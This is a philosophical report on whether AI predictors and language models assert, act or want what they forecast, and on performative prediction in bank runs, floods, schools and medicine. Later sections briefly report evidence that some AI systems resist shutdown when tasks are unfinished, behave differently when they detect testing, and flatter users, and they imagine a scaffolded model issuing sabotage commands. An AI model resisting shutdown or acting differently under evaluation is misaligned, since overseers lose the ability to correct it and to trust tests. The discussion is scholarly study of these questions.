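Models might instead speak for the people behind them. Philip Nickel (2013) compares artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is making the request even though his daughter says the words. Williams and Bayne object that nobody plays the father's part in most chatbot replies, since software generates the words without anyone choosing or checking them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for some of what they produce. He concludes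 that either chatbots don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

The proxy view fits the bank model better than it fits a chatbot. Green and Michel (2022) describe a police department that endorses in advance whatever traffic fines its system issues, and a central bank could adopt the model's daily number in the same way. The central bank would then be the speaker, and would presumably publish the number because it wants to prevent runs.

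A forecast may also have no speaker. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that language models pass on human knowledge as libraries and printing presses do, without beliefs or desires of their own. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy descends from a page that someone wrote. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that swaps names in existing sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

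Lederman and Mahowald think this idea has more trouble with names that a model invents for new things, since those names have no earlier use to inherit a meaning from. An intention to refer to the thing would explain how such a name gets its meaning, so these names may be evidence that language models have intentions. But a speaker can intend to name something without wanting it, as meteorologists do when they name hurricanes.

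Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning whether or not the chatbot has a mind. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent, and it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." This was false, and it could be false only because the words had their ordinary meaning.

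A bare number depends more on convention for its meaning. Without the label "probability of a run within the week", 0.7 could be a temperature or a price. With the label, it can be accurate or inaccurate even if nobody has asserted it, like a reading on a gauge. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also compares chatbots to scientific instruments, but he holds that their outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only in a game of make-believe that we play with them. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with calculators. I think their objection is reasonable for chatbots, but the bank model can fairly be compared to a calculator.

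Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, presents the dispute as a puzzle about communicative desires, such as the desire to answer a question. It is implausible that language models have such desires and perform speech acts, but also implausible that they don't. If we assume that a chatbot wants to answer us, we can predict that it will reply "Madrid" when we ask for the capital of Spain, but it is hard to believe that a program wants us to know about Madrid. The puzzle is a real difficulty for chatbots, but it hardly arises for the bank model, whose numbers we can predict from past frequencies without mentioning desires. Even if chatbots do have communicative desires, it doesn't follow that they want the events they write about to happen.

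### Forecasting a famine

Suppose a chatbot really can assert things, and it asserts, "There will be a famine in the north by March." What would this show about its desires?

According to Paul Grice, an asserter intends the listener to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. All three intentions concern the listener's mind. Searle held that an assertion expresses a belief, while an order expresses a desire that the listener do something. Someone who asserts that there will be a famine therefore expresses that belief and, at most, a wish for the listener to share it, but not a wish for famine.

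We can check this by adding a denial, as Cariani does with knowledge. "There will be a famine, but I don't believe there will" is absurd, but a relief worker might say "There will be a famine, and I desperately hope I'm wrong." An order sounds absurd if the speaker denies the desire: "Send grain, but I don't want you to."

People sometimes assert things because they want them to happen. A relief worker and a grain speculator might both tell a minister that a famine is coming. The relief worker wants the minister to send food in time to prevent it, while the speculator has full warehouses and wants people to panic and start hoarding. Both want the minister to believe the same assertion, but they want opposite outcomes. To discover what the speculator wants, we would have to look at his warehouses or at what he does next. Likewise, if a model asserted that a famine was coming, we would need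 other evidence to learn whether it wanted one.

A forecaster might also hope for a famine because it would prove her right. Benton and Turri's point about credit explains why she could have this hope, but her forecast doesn't express it, since a colleague with no interest in her reputation could make the same forecast.

The idea that forecasts express desires is even less plausible when the forecasts are probabilities. Thursday's output gives a run a probability of 0.7 and no run 0.3, so the model would have to want both. People can have mixed desires, but the model would also want the run more whenever the evidence for it improved, and most people don't come to want an illness as their symptoms get worse. At most, someone who issued 0.7 as a statement of the odds would want the supervisor to be 70 per cent confident that a run was coming.

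The argument that a predictor wants what it predicts has as a premise that issuing an output is an action. That premise gains support if the output is an assertion. But a desire to inform the listener then explains the action, so no desire for the predicted event is needed. This is a serious problem for the argument under the belief-guided version of the action-based theory. The simple version still implies that a relief worker whose warnings regularly set off hoarding wants famine, just as it implies that a barometer wants boats to stay in harbour.

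### When a statement about the future is an order

Some statements about the future express a wish that they come true. Anscombe's "I am going to take a walk" is one of them, although it has the same form as "I am going to be sick" and can inform a listener just as well. The two differ when the predicted event doesn't happen. If the speaker isn't sick, she misjudged her condition, and her statement was mistaken in the way the detective's list can be. If she said she would walk but stays in her chair, she may not have misjudged anything, and may have changed her mind or failed to do what she intended.

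Anscombe's other example is a harder case for the claim that forecasts don't express desires, because it concerns what someone else will do. A doctor tells a patient in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." This informs the patient, gives the nurse an order, and may also express the doctor's decision. The doctor wants the patient taken to the theatre, and his sentence expresses that. He hasn't worked out from evidence what the nurse is likely to do.

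A clerk could say the same words just to pass on information from the day's schedule. If the nurse never comes, the clerk was wrong about what would happen. But if the doctor says the words and the nurse ignores him, she is at fault for disobeying, because he has authority over her and means her to act on what he says.

A model's output could have authority if an institution gave it some. Suppose the central bank makes a rule that any bank with a forecast above 0.6 must close for a day. Thursday's 0.7 then works as an order for the bank to close, not for depositors to start a run. The wish behind the order is the central bank's, since it wrote the rule.

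Searle calls an attempt to get someone to do something a directive. Some directives, such as requests and pleas, don't require authority. A forecast would be the model's own directive only if the model produced it to get someone to act, and the bank model has no information about how people respond.

Training also treats the bank model's outputs like the detective's list. When an output doesn't match what happened, the training program adjusts the model and leaves the record of events unchanged.

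A language model's probabilities can work like the wife's shopping list when software uses them to write. Suppose the model gives the word "famine" a probability of 0.6 at some point in a text, but over many draws the software picks it only a quarter of the time. The programmer will fix the software and leave the probabilities as they are. In that respect the probabilities are instructions to the software, but they concern how often to write "famine", and the software can follow them perfectly even if no famine occurs.

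## Do outputs become the model's actions when people or programs act on them?

Even if computing a number is not an action, the output may become the model's action when people or programs act on it. Suppose a model forecasts floods in river towns. In one town, a minister reads a forecast of 0.8 and orders an evacuation. In another, a program closes a flood barrier whenever the forecast passes 0.7, with nobody watching. In a third, a scaffold gives the gauge readings to a language model, lets it continue the text, and runs whatever it writes as a command to the barrier's motors. It is natural to say that the model in the first town only informed the minister, but that the models in the other two towns closed the barriers.

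### Stretching an action to take in its results

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called our habit of describing an action by its results the "accordion effect". *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) describes his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed Paul, stretching the description like an accordion to include more of what followed. Similarly, Davidson's example is of a man who alerts a burglar by flicking a switch.

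Feinberg's version is narrower than Davidson's because it needs a verb whose meaning includes the result, as "kill" includes causing a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident by running a red light. The verb can also give the wrong meaning when another person acts in between, since getting someone to move his finger is not the same as moving it for him. Fockner thinks these limits make sense because Feinberg started from sentences like "Peter killed Paul" and wanted to show that they contain an implicit claim about causation, which is already explicit in "Peter caused Paul's death."

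The limit about other people fits the flood forecasts. The forecast led the minister to evacuate the town, but nobody would say that the model evacuated it. "The model closed the barrier" sounds more natural, but we also say "the wind closed the door", so the verb can't show that the model acted. Davidson thought that such sentences about inanimate things are just short for saying that one event caused another.

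The accordion effect also has to start from an action. If someone jogs a woman's elbow and her coffee spills on the carpet, neither spilling the coffee nor ruining the carpet is her act. Connecting the flood model to a barrier's motors therefore gives its output more effects but can't turn that output into an action.

### When someone else chooses in between

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how people pick out one cause from the many conditions an event depends on. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, traces their account to two principles. The first is that people look for something abnormal, so they blame a fire on a short circuit rather than on the oxygen in the room, unless the room is a laboratory that was supposed to contain no oxygen. The second is that people treat free choices as special. If someone freely and knowingly exploits a situation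 that an earlier event created, his act breaks the causal connection between that event and the result.

By the principle about choice, the evacuation is the minister's doing. She knew what the forecast was, could have waited, and gave the order to clear the town. Nobody makes such a choice between the forecast and the barrier's motors, and the law treats machinery differently from people. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a man who kills with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when someone disturbs it. The law regards him as killing his victim directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, as when only one of the gun's six chambers is loaded. A language model's random sampling also leaves something to chance, in a more elaborate way.

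But the spring-gun's owner is the killer, and the gun is only his means. In the towns with automatic barriers, the causal chain likewise runs back through the model to the engineers who chose the threshold or wrote the scaffold. According to *Causation in the Law*, the law sometimes holds people responsible for what their machines cause even when they did nothing to cause it themselves. Removing the minister makes the output produce its effects more reliably, which supports the premise that the output tends to bring about p, but not the premise that issuing the output is an action.

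The principle about abnormality is no better as a sign of agency. Investigators asking why a flood barrier closed during a storm would name the rising river as the cause. They would name the model if the barrier closed on a dry day, so people would call the model the cause mostly when it malfunctions.

Hart and Honoré's principle may overstate how completely the minister's choice breaks the causal chain. *Causation in the Law* suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity, and a forecast of 0.8 is a reason to evacuate. The entry describes an English case in which young offenders vandalised yachts while a government department had them on an outing. Their choices may not have broken the causal chain back to the department, because the vandalism was rather predictable.

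The legal scholars Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright doubt that the special treatment of choices is about causation at all. They think judges who appeal to common sense here are really deciding legal policy, and Stapleton calls such appeals "an empty slogan". Summers replies with psychological experiments that suggest ordinary people do follow Hart and Honoré's principles.

This dispute matters more to blame than to desire. The grain speculator who predicted a famine wanted people to hoard, and the fact that each of them chose freely didn't make him want it any less. So the absence of a free choice between the flood model's output and its effect can't show that the model wants that effect.

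### The reversal test

The following argument, the reversal test, is original to this report. It keeps one flood model unchanged and varies what the model's output is connected to.

Suppose the chance of a flood tonight is 0.8 if nobody intervenes, and the model returns 0.8. One scaffold serves the owners of a dam upstream. When the forecast passes 0.7, it opens the sluices to protect the dam, which sends more water downstream and raises the chance of a flood in the town to 0.95. The other scaffold serves the town. When the forecast passes 0.7, it closes the barrier, which lowers the chance to 0.05. If the forecast stays below 0.7, neither scaffold does anything and the chance remains 0.8. The difference a high forecast makes to the chance of a flood is therefore

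0.95 − 0.80 = +0.15 with the dam's scaffold, and

0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75 with the town's scaffold.

The model's parameters, input and output are the same in both cases, and an engineer could switch from one to the other by moving a cable while the model is idle. If outputs count as actions, the simple version implies that the model wants a flood before she moves the cable and no flood afterwards. Two identical copies of the model running at once, one in each scaffold, would have opposite desires.

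A person's wants don't change when someone secretly changes what her actions do. Suppose a woman presses a button to close a barrier and save a town from flooding, but someone has secretly rewired the button to open the sluices. She still wants to save the town.

The test counts against only the simple version. The belief-guided version gives the right answer about the woman, because she does what she believes will save the town. It also implies that the flood model has no desire in either case, because the model has no information about the cable. On the function version, the model's states keep whatever functions training gave them, since moving a cable doesn't change how the model was trained.

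A defender of the simple version could reply that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Perhaps the model's desire for a flood depends on its surroundings in the same way. This reply shows that the reversal involves no contradiction, but it makes the desire useless for explaining anything. The woman's desire to save the town explains why she pressed the button, but the model's supposed desire for a flood can't explain why it returned 0.8, since it would have returned the same number with the opposite desire.

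A better reply is that the model and its scaffold together want the flood. On this view, no desire reverses when the engineer moves the cable, because she has taken one system apart and built another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a similar view of the characters in the simulated town. The best candidate for a character's desire is a sentence in its memory file that begins "You desire that". They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing, but they attribute the desire to the whole character.

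This reply seems right about the characters, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the predictor itself wants anything. It also doesn't imply that every system combining a model with a motor has desires. The flood model and its barrier, for example, are together still much like a thermostat.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems around this division. They would put any agency a system needs into its scaffold, where people can inspect it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a given harm if the answer is released and the probability if it is withheld. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold.

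Suppose the predictor gives the harm a probability of 0.02 if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.01 if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −3.89 and −4.60, a difference of about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5 the scaffold withholds the answer, and with a threshold of 1 it releases it. The predictor returns the same two numbers in both cases, so the designers' choice of threshold determines whether the scaffold releases the answer. A malicious engineer could use the same predictor in a scaffold that carries out only the plans with the highest forecast harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and that people could still make the predictor part of an agent.

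### How a predicted word becomes the next word

The language model in the third town differs from the flood model because its outputs come back to it as inputs. Suppose the text contains a gauge reading of 4.1 metres and ends with a prompt for a command. The model gives "close" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.3. In training, the actual next word was already in the record, but here there is no next word until the software draws one. If it draws "close", that becomes the actual next word, and the model receives it just as if a person had typed it.

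If the model then gives "barrier" a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the whole command is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the scaffold will close the barrier in slightly more than half of such runs, although the model and the readings are the same every time.

Each draw also affects what sort of person seems to be writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the software draws "sentient", the model then has to predict what else someone who believes in sentient rutabagas would say. The later text will tend to be consistent with such an author, even though nothing in the model was committed to one before the draw.

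Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. Some of its authors believed one set of claims, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions. The articles didn't say which kind of author wrote them. Andreas trained a small language model on them and had it write new articles. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with the first set of beliefs and 33 per cent with the second, while the other 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both. Halfway through an article, the kind of author could be identified from the model's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average state for authors of the first kind, 89 per cent of what it wrote came from their set of claims.

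The model's articles contradict one another, so Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate. In a model trained on many people's writing, beliefs belong only to the particular authors it is modelling.

The same seems true of attitudes. Andreas describes a model that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value. The unit affected the text much as a reviewer's opinion would, but this is no reason to think that the model liked the products it praised.

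### The model, the character or the whole system?

If anything in the third town acts when the barrier closes, it could be the model, the character whose words the model predicts, or the model together with its scaffold. The model alone is the weakest candidate, because it would continue a saboteur's text as readily as a careful engineer's.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. This explains how its words can express a goal that the underlying model doesn't have, just as an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't want anyone dead. Unlike a poisoning on stage, though, the character's commands have real effects when a scaffold, the program connected to the model, runs them. If the scaffold controls a dam's floodgates and the model's text turns into a story about sabotage, the commands may flood a town even though nothing in the model wanted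 that.

A character can't move a barrier unless a system acts on the text. On an action-based theory, the character's goal is a real desire only if something is disposed to pursue it, and the obvious candidate is the model and scaffold together. As long as the goal is evident in the text, the model proposes steps towards it and the scaffold carries them out. The character and the whole system may then be the same agent, described in two ways. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation produces a separate agent.

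The best evidence for such agents comes from coding agents, which are language models with scaffolds that let them edit files and run programs. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these systems can divide a large job into parts, write code in several files, test it and try again when a plan fails. The systems often write down a plan and then follow it. It is natural to say that such a system believes certain things about the code and wants to meet the user's requirements. But Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations, because users set the agents' goals, and the agents have no lasting memory and may have only shallow dispositions.

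The reservation about goals is the weakest. Employees also get many of their goals from other people, and a nurse told to keep a patient warm may still want the patient to be warm. Some recent systems also do things that no user asked for. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that some systems resist shutdown when they have not finished a task, though the resistance still serves a task that came from someone else.

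Goldstein and Levinstein say that each session starts from a blank slate, which is too strong as a general claim about systems in 2026. Simulated characters in 2023 already carried memories from one day to the next, and some coding agents now save notes that later sessions can read. These notes are stored in the scaffold's files and don't change the model's parameters, so the memory belongs to the whole system. A lack of memory would be stronger evidence against having long-term projects than against having desires, since a man who can't form new memories can still want a glass of water.

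Their worry about shallow dispositions is more serious. They draw on Raphaël Millière (2025), who argues that current training methods produce tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do. A coding agent's behaviour reflects its original training, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may have no clear order of priority. If so, what looks like one set of desires may be a mix of tendencies from these different sources.

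Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could still produce the varied behaviour, and that some of the inconsistency could be lying. Chatbots' tendency to flatter users is consistent with this, but also with a shallow habit of agreeing. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some systems detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. A system with a hidden goal might do this, but so might one whose behaviour simply depends on the prompt. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary the prompts and see which goals persist, as Goldstein and Levinstein propose.

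A version of the reversal test could help. Suppose an engineer swaps the barrier's commands, so that "close" now opens it, and records the change in the manual. The flood model would return the same number as before. A coding agent whose job is to keep the town dry might read the manual, or notice the water rising, and send "open" instead. If it adapted reliably to many such changes, it would have the kind of disposition that the belief-guided version requires. The system as a whole would have this disposition even if the model inside it had only predicted what a competent engineer would type. But the system would want a dry town, not the word "open" that the model predicted.

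## How can a forecast change the event it forecasts?

When the flood model returned 0.8 in the town with the automatic barrier, the barrier closed and the chance of a flood fell to 0.05. The forecast was a good estimate of the chance of a flood if nothing responded to it, but it was far too high once the barrier closed. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to performative utterances, which, like Austin's bet, carry out an act. The comparison is loose, since saying that a bank run is likely isn't itself a bank run.

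### From Morgenstern to the proofs of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that when someone with authority publishes an economic forecast, people react to it, and their reactions change the outcome. Morgenstern thought this made forecasting social events different in kind from forecasting natural ones, such as eclipses, which happen regardless of what people expect.

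Morgenstern was thinking of forecasts that defeat themselves. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in 1948 and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails.

A forecaster who knows how people will react to her forecast can try to allow for their reaction. But if she changes the forecast, people will react to the new number, so she has to allow for that too, and it isn't obvious that this process ever ends. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, proved that under one condition there is always a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it.

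Let p be the announced probability of an event and f(p) its probability once people have reacted. An accurate public forecast is a fixed point, meaning a number for which

f(p) = p.

A fixed point exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the resulting probability jump. The gap f(p) − p can't be negative when the forecaster announces 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when she announces 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must be zero for some announcement from 0 to 1, and that announcement is a fixed point.

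Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast, as the flood barrier shows. Any forecast up to 0.7 leaves the barrier open and the chance of a flood at 0.8, so the forecast is too low. Any forecast above 0.7 closes the barrier and cuts the chance to 0.05, so the forecast is too high. The dam's scaffold, which opens the sluices when the forecast passes 0.7, also makes the result jump, yet it has a fixed point at 0.95. Continuity guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but it isn't necessary for one.

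The 1954 proofs don't explain how to find the fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make calibrated forecasts even if the response jumps, as long as she may randomise. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the flood town, she could announce slightly less than 0.7 on a random 13 nights in 15 and slightly more on the other two. Floods would then follow on

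(13 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.05)/15 = 0.7

of those nights, so anyone who rounded her forecasts to 0.7 would find them perfectly calibrated. But the barrier would stay open on most nights, whereas a forecast of 0.8 every night would have kept the town dry 95 per cent of the time. Perdomo gives a similar warning about his own result. He shows that forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

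### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers came late to this problem because their standard theory assumes that a model doesn't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption and distinguished two ways a model can be good. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear after its release, so retraining on those data produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the best average score when every possible model is scored on the data its own release would produce.

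Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p.

The stable forecast, or fixed point, is 0.75. Suppose the score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so that lower is better. The stable forecast scores 0.1875. A forecast of about 0.83 exaggerates, since it raises the chance of heads only to about 0.77, but it scores better, at 0.1833, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. The extra bias lowers the score by more than the exaggeration raises it.

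A forecaster can get a better score by finding out what the world is like or by pushing it towards a state that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Developers who simply retrain a model on recent data are learning. They can confirm that the model is stable using only the data they have, but as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model.

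### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

The same bank can have several accurate forecasts on the same day. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the resulting probability of a run is

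f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product in brackets is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, meaning that each forecast is accurate if the newspaper prints it. If it prints 0.1, readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.1, but if it prints 0.9, they panic and the chance is 0.9.

Suppose the newspaper starts with some other number, observes how often runs follow, and prints that frequency as its next forecast. Starting from 0.5, the first update gives

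0.5 − 1.5(0.4)(−0.1)(−0.4) = 0.476.

Starting from 0.7, it gives

0.7 − 1.5(0.6)(0.1)(−0.2) = 0.718.

Continuing in the same way produces these forecasts:

| Updates | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

The forecasts drift towards 0.1 from one starting point and 0.9 from the other, although neither number is built into the procedure as a target. Each update only corrects the last forecast to match what followed it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the fixed point such procedures reach depends on accidents such as the starting value. A newspaper that began at 0.61 instead of 0.59 would end up reporting a doomed bank instead of a safe one.

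The slope of f explains the drift. Near 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so each update shrinks the error to about 40 per cent of its previous size, and near 0.9 each update shrinks it to about 64 per cent. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so any error grows by more than a fifth with each update. The forecast 0.6 is still performatively stable, because a newspaper that printed exactly 0.6 would have no reason to change it, but in practice even the smallest error would make the forecast drift away.

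This can't happen if people respond weakly enough. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the scoring, retraining leads to a single stable model if the data change little when the model changes. For a single probability, it is enough that the absolute value of the slope of f never exceeds some fixed number below 1.

The calculation also assumes that the same forecast always has the same effect. A bank that has failed can't suffer another run next week, so the newspaper would need to learn from many similar banks. Depositors might also ignore a third warning if the first two were false alarms. Researchers have since extended the theory to audiences that remember past forecasts.

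### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Traffic forecasts often make themselves less accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert after an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system shows that a small country road is faster, so many of them take it and it jams. If every driver has the same app and follows its recommendation, the response is close to a jump, like the flood barrier's, and there may be no accurate forecast the app can give everyone.

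A public warning about an epidemic can work more gradually. Suppose health officials announce the probability p that a city's hospitals will run out of beds this month, and people reduce their contact with others in proportion to it. Let the resulting probability be

g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If people hear no forecast, they behave as they would after a forecast of zero, and the probability that the hospitals won't cope is 0.9. If an official announces 0.9, frightened people stay at home and the probability falls to 0.18. If the hospitals then cope, critics may call the forecast a false alarm, even though 0.9 was the correct probability without the announcement.

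The fixed point is 0.5, where the forecast equals the probability that results from announcing it. If officials start at 0.9 and keep changing their forecast to match the probability that followed the last one, they announce 0.9, 0.18, 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66. They overshoot each time, but the error shrinks by a fifth at each step, so the forecasts approach 0.5. If people reacted more strongly, with g(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely. A forecast of 0.5 would still be accurate, but officials would never reach it by correcting their last error.

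Officials should also care more about keeping hospital beds available than about accuracy here. With the original response, hospitals run out of beds half the time if officials announce an accurate 0.5, but less than a fifth of the time if they announce a badly inaccurate 0.9. However, officials who exaggerated every month would probably lose the public's trust, and their warnings would stop working.

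The size of the audience also changes the result. If only a quarter of the population hears or believes the forecast, the response might be 0.9 − 0.2p. The accurate forecast is then 0.75 rather than 0.5.

Different parts of an audience can even react to a forecast in opposite ways. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study models built from data on a sample of people, such as an app's existing users, and then applied to a wider population. In the worst case they consider, the predictions lead the existing users to behave as predicted and the wider population to do the opposite. The model would then look accurate in the developers' records just before it failed on the wider population. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it from people who have reacted to them.

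### Evidence from schools, hospitals and markets

A forecast's effect on the outcome is hard to measure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a model usually gives the same forecast to everyone with the same characteristics. If people with high risk forecasts do badly, the cause could be the forecast or the characteristics that produced it. Researchers can separate the two if the forecasts include some randomness or come in discrete categories, because nearly identical people may then receive different forecasts.

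Wisconsin's public schools provided such a case. From 2012 the state ran an early-warning system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) say that a high-risk label should make its own prediction less likely to come true, because it should bring the student extra help. The system gave this label when a student's estimated chance, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line were nearly identical apart from their labels, so the researchers compared 1,888 students within 0.01 of it.

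Students who received the high-risk label rather than the moderate one were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimated effect of moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

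The system's scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating. Schools may have caused some of this error by helping students predicted to drop out, but most of it was probably ordinary error. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 45 points, while the label's estimated effect was about 5 points. The effect might have been larger for students far below the cutoff.

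Weak follow-up could explain the small effect. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help the students received.

Randomised trials of similar systems were also disappointing. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe one that the US Department of Education began in 2014, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Roughly half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent than in the other schools, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. These trials tested the forecasts together with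 whatever the schools did in response, so they can't show whether the forecasts were poor or the help was ineffective.

In medicine, the recent work is mostly theoretical. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model of six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

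Suppose 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 per cent survive that long with the therapy and 30 per cent without it. Once the centre follows the model and stops giving the therapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, the gap in survival between the groups widens from 20 percentage points to 40. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, which looks like success, although more patients are dying. If the developers retrain it, it will predict a 0.3 chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and later records will match that prediction.

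*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would slow the cycle but leave the model with less to learn from. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use proofs and illustrative simulations to show how such harm can happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

The best-known historical case is the Black-Scholes-Merton model in finance, which estimates what an option should cost. An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something later at a fixed price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who argued in 2003 that the model "made itself true" because traders used it. MacKenzie later distinguished between models that people merely use, models that change what people do, and models that make the world more like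 themselves. The 2026 paper claims that all deployed machine-learning systems at least change what people do. The Wisconsin results are a reason to be cautious about this claim, since about two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, yet its effect on students remains uncertain.

### When a forecast raises the chance of what it forecasts

The second premise of the argument about desire is that the output tends to bring about p. Whether it does depends on how likely p is with the output and how likely it would have been without it. An accurate forecast can raise the chance of an event, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 0.9 triples that chance and printing 0.1 cuts it by two-thirds, and both forecasts are accurate. In the epidemic, the chance of a bed shortage would be 0.9 without a forecast, and the accurate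 forecast lowers it to 0.5. An accurate forecast of tomorrow's eclipse has no effect on whether the eclipse happens.

A forecast also doesn't have to come true to satisfy the premise. If the newspaper prints 0.5, the chance of a run is 0.476, which is below the forecast but still well above 0.3.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives four conditions for a prophecy to fulfil itself: credibility, employment, employment sensitivity and realisation. Roughly, people must believe the forecast and act on it, the outcome must depend on what they do, and the predicted outcome must occur. The first three can change without any change to the model. For example, a mortality model would lose its influence if a hospital stopped trusting it, or kept reading its forecasts but treated every patient the same way.

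Mertens also includes cases in which a forecast changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. Suppose doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts his death, and he would have died that week anyway. The forecast contributed to how he died but didn't make his death more likely, so it fits "bring about" only in a weak sense. For the model to have a tendency to bring about deaths, some patients would have to die who would otherwise have lived.

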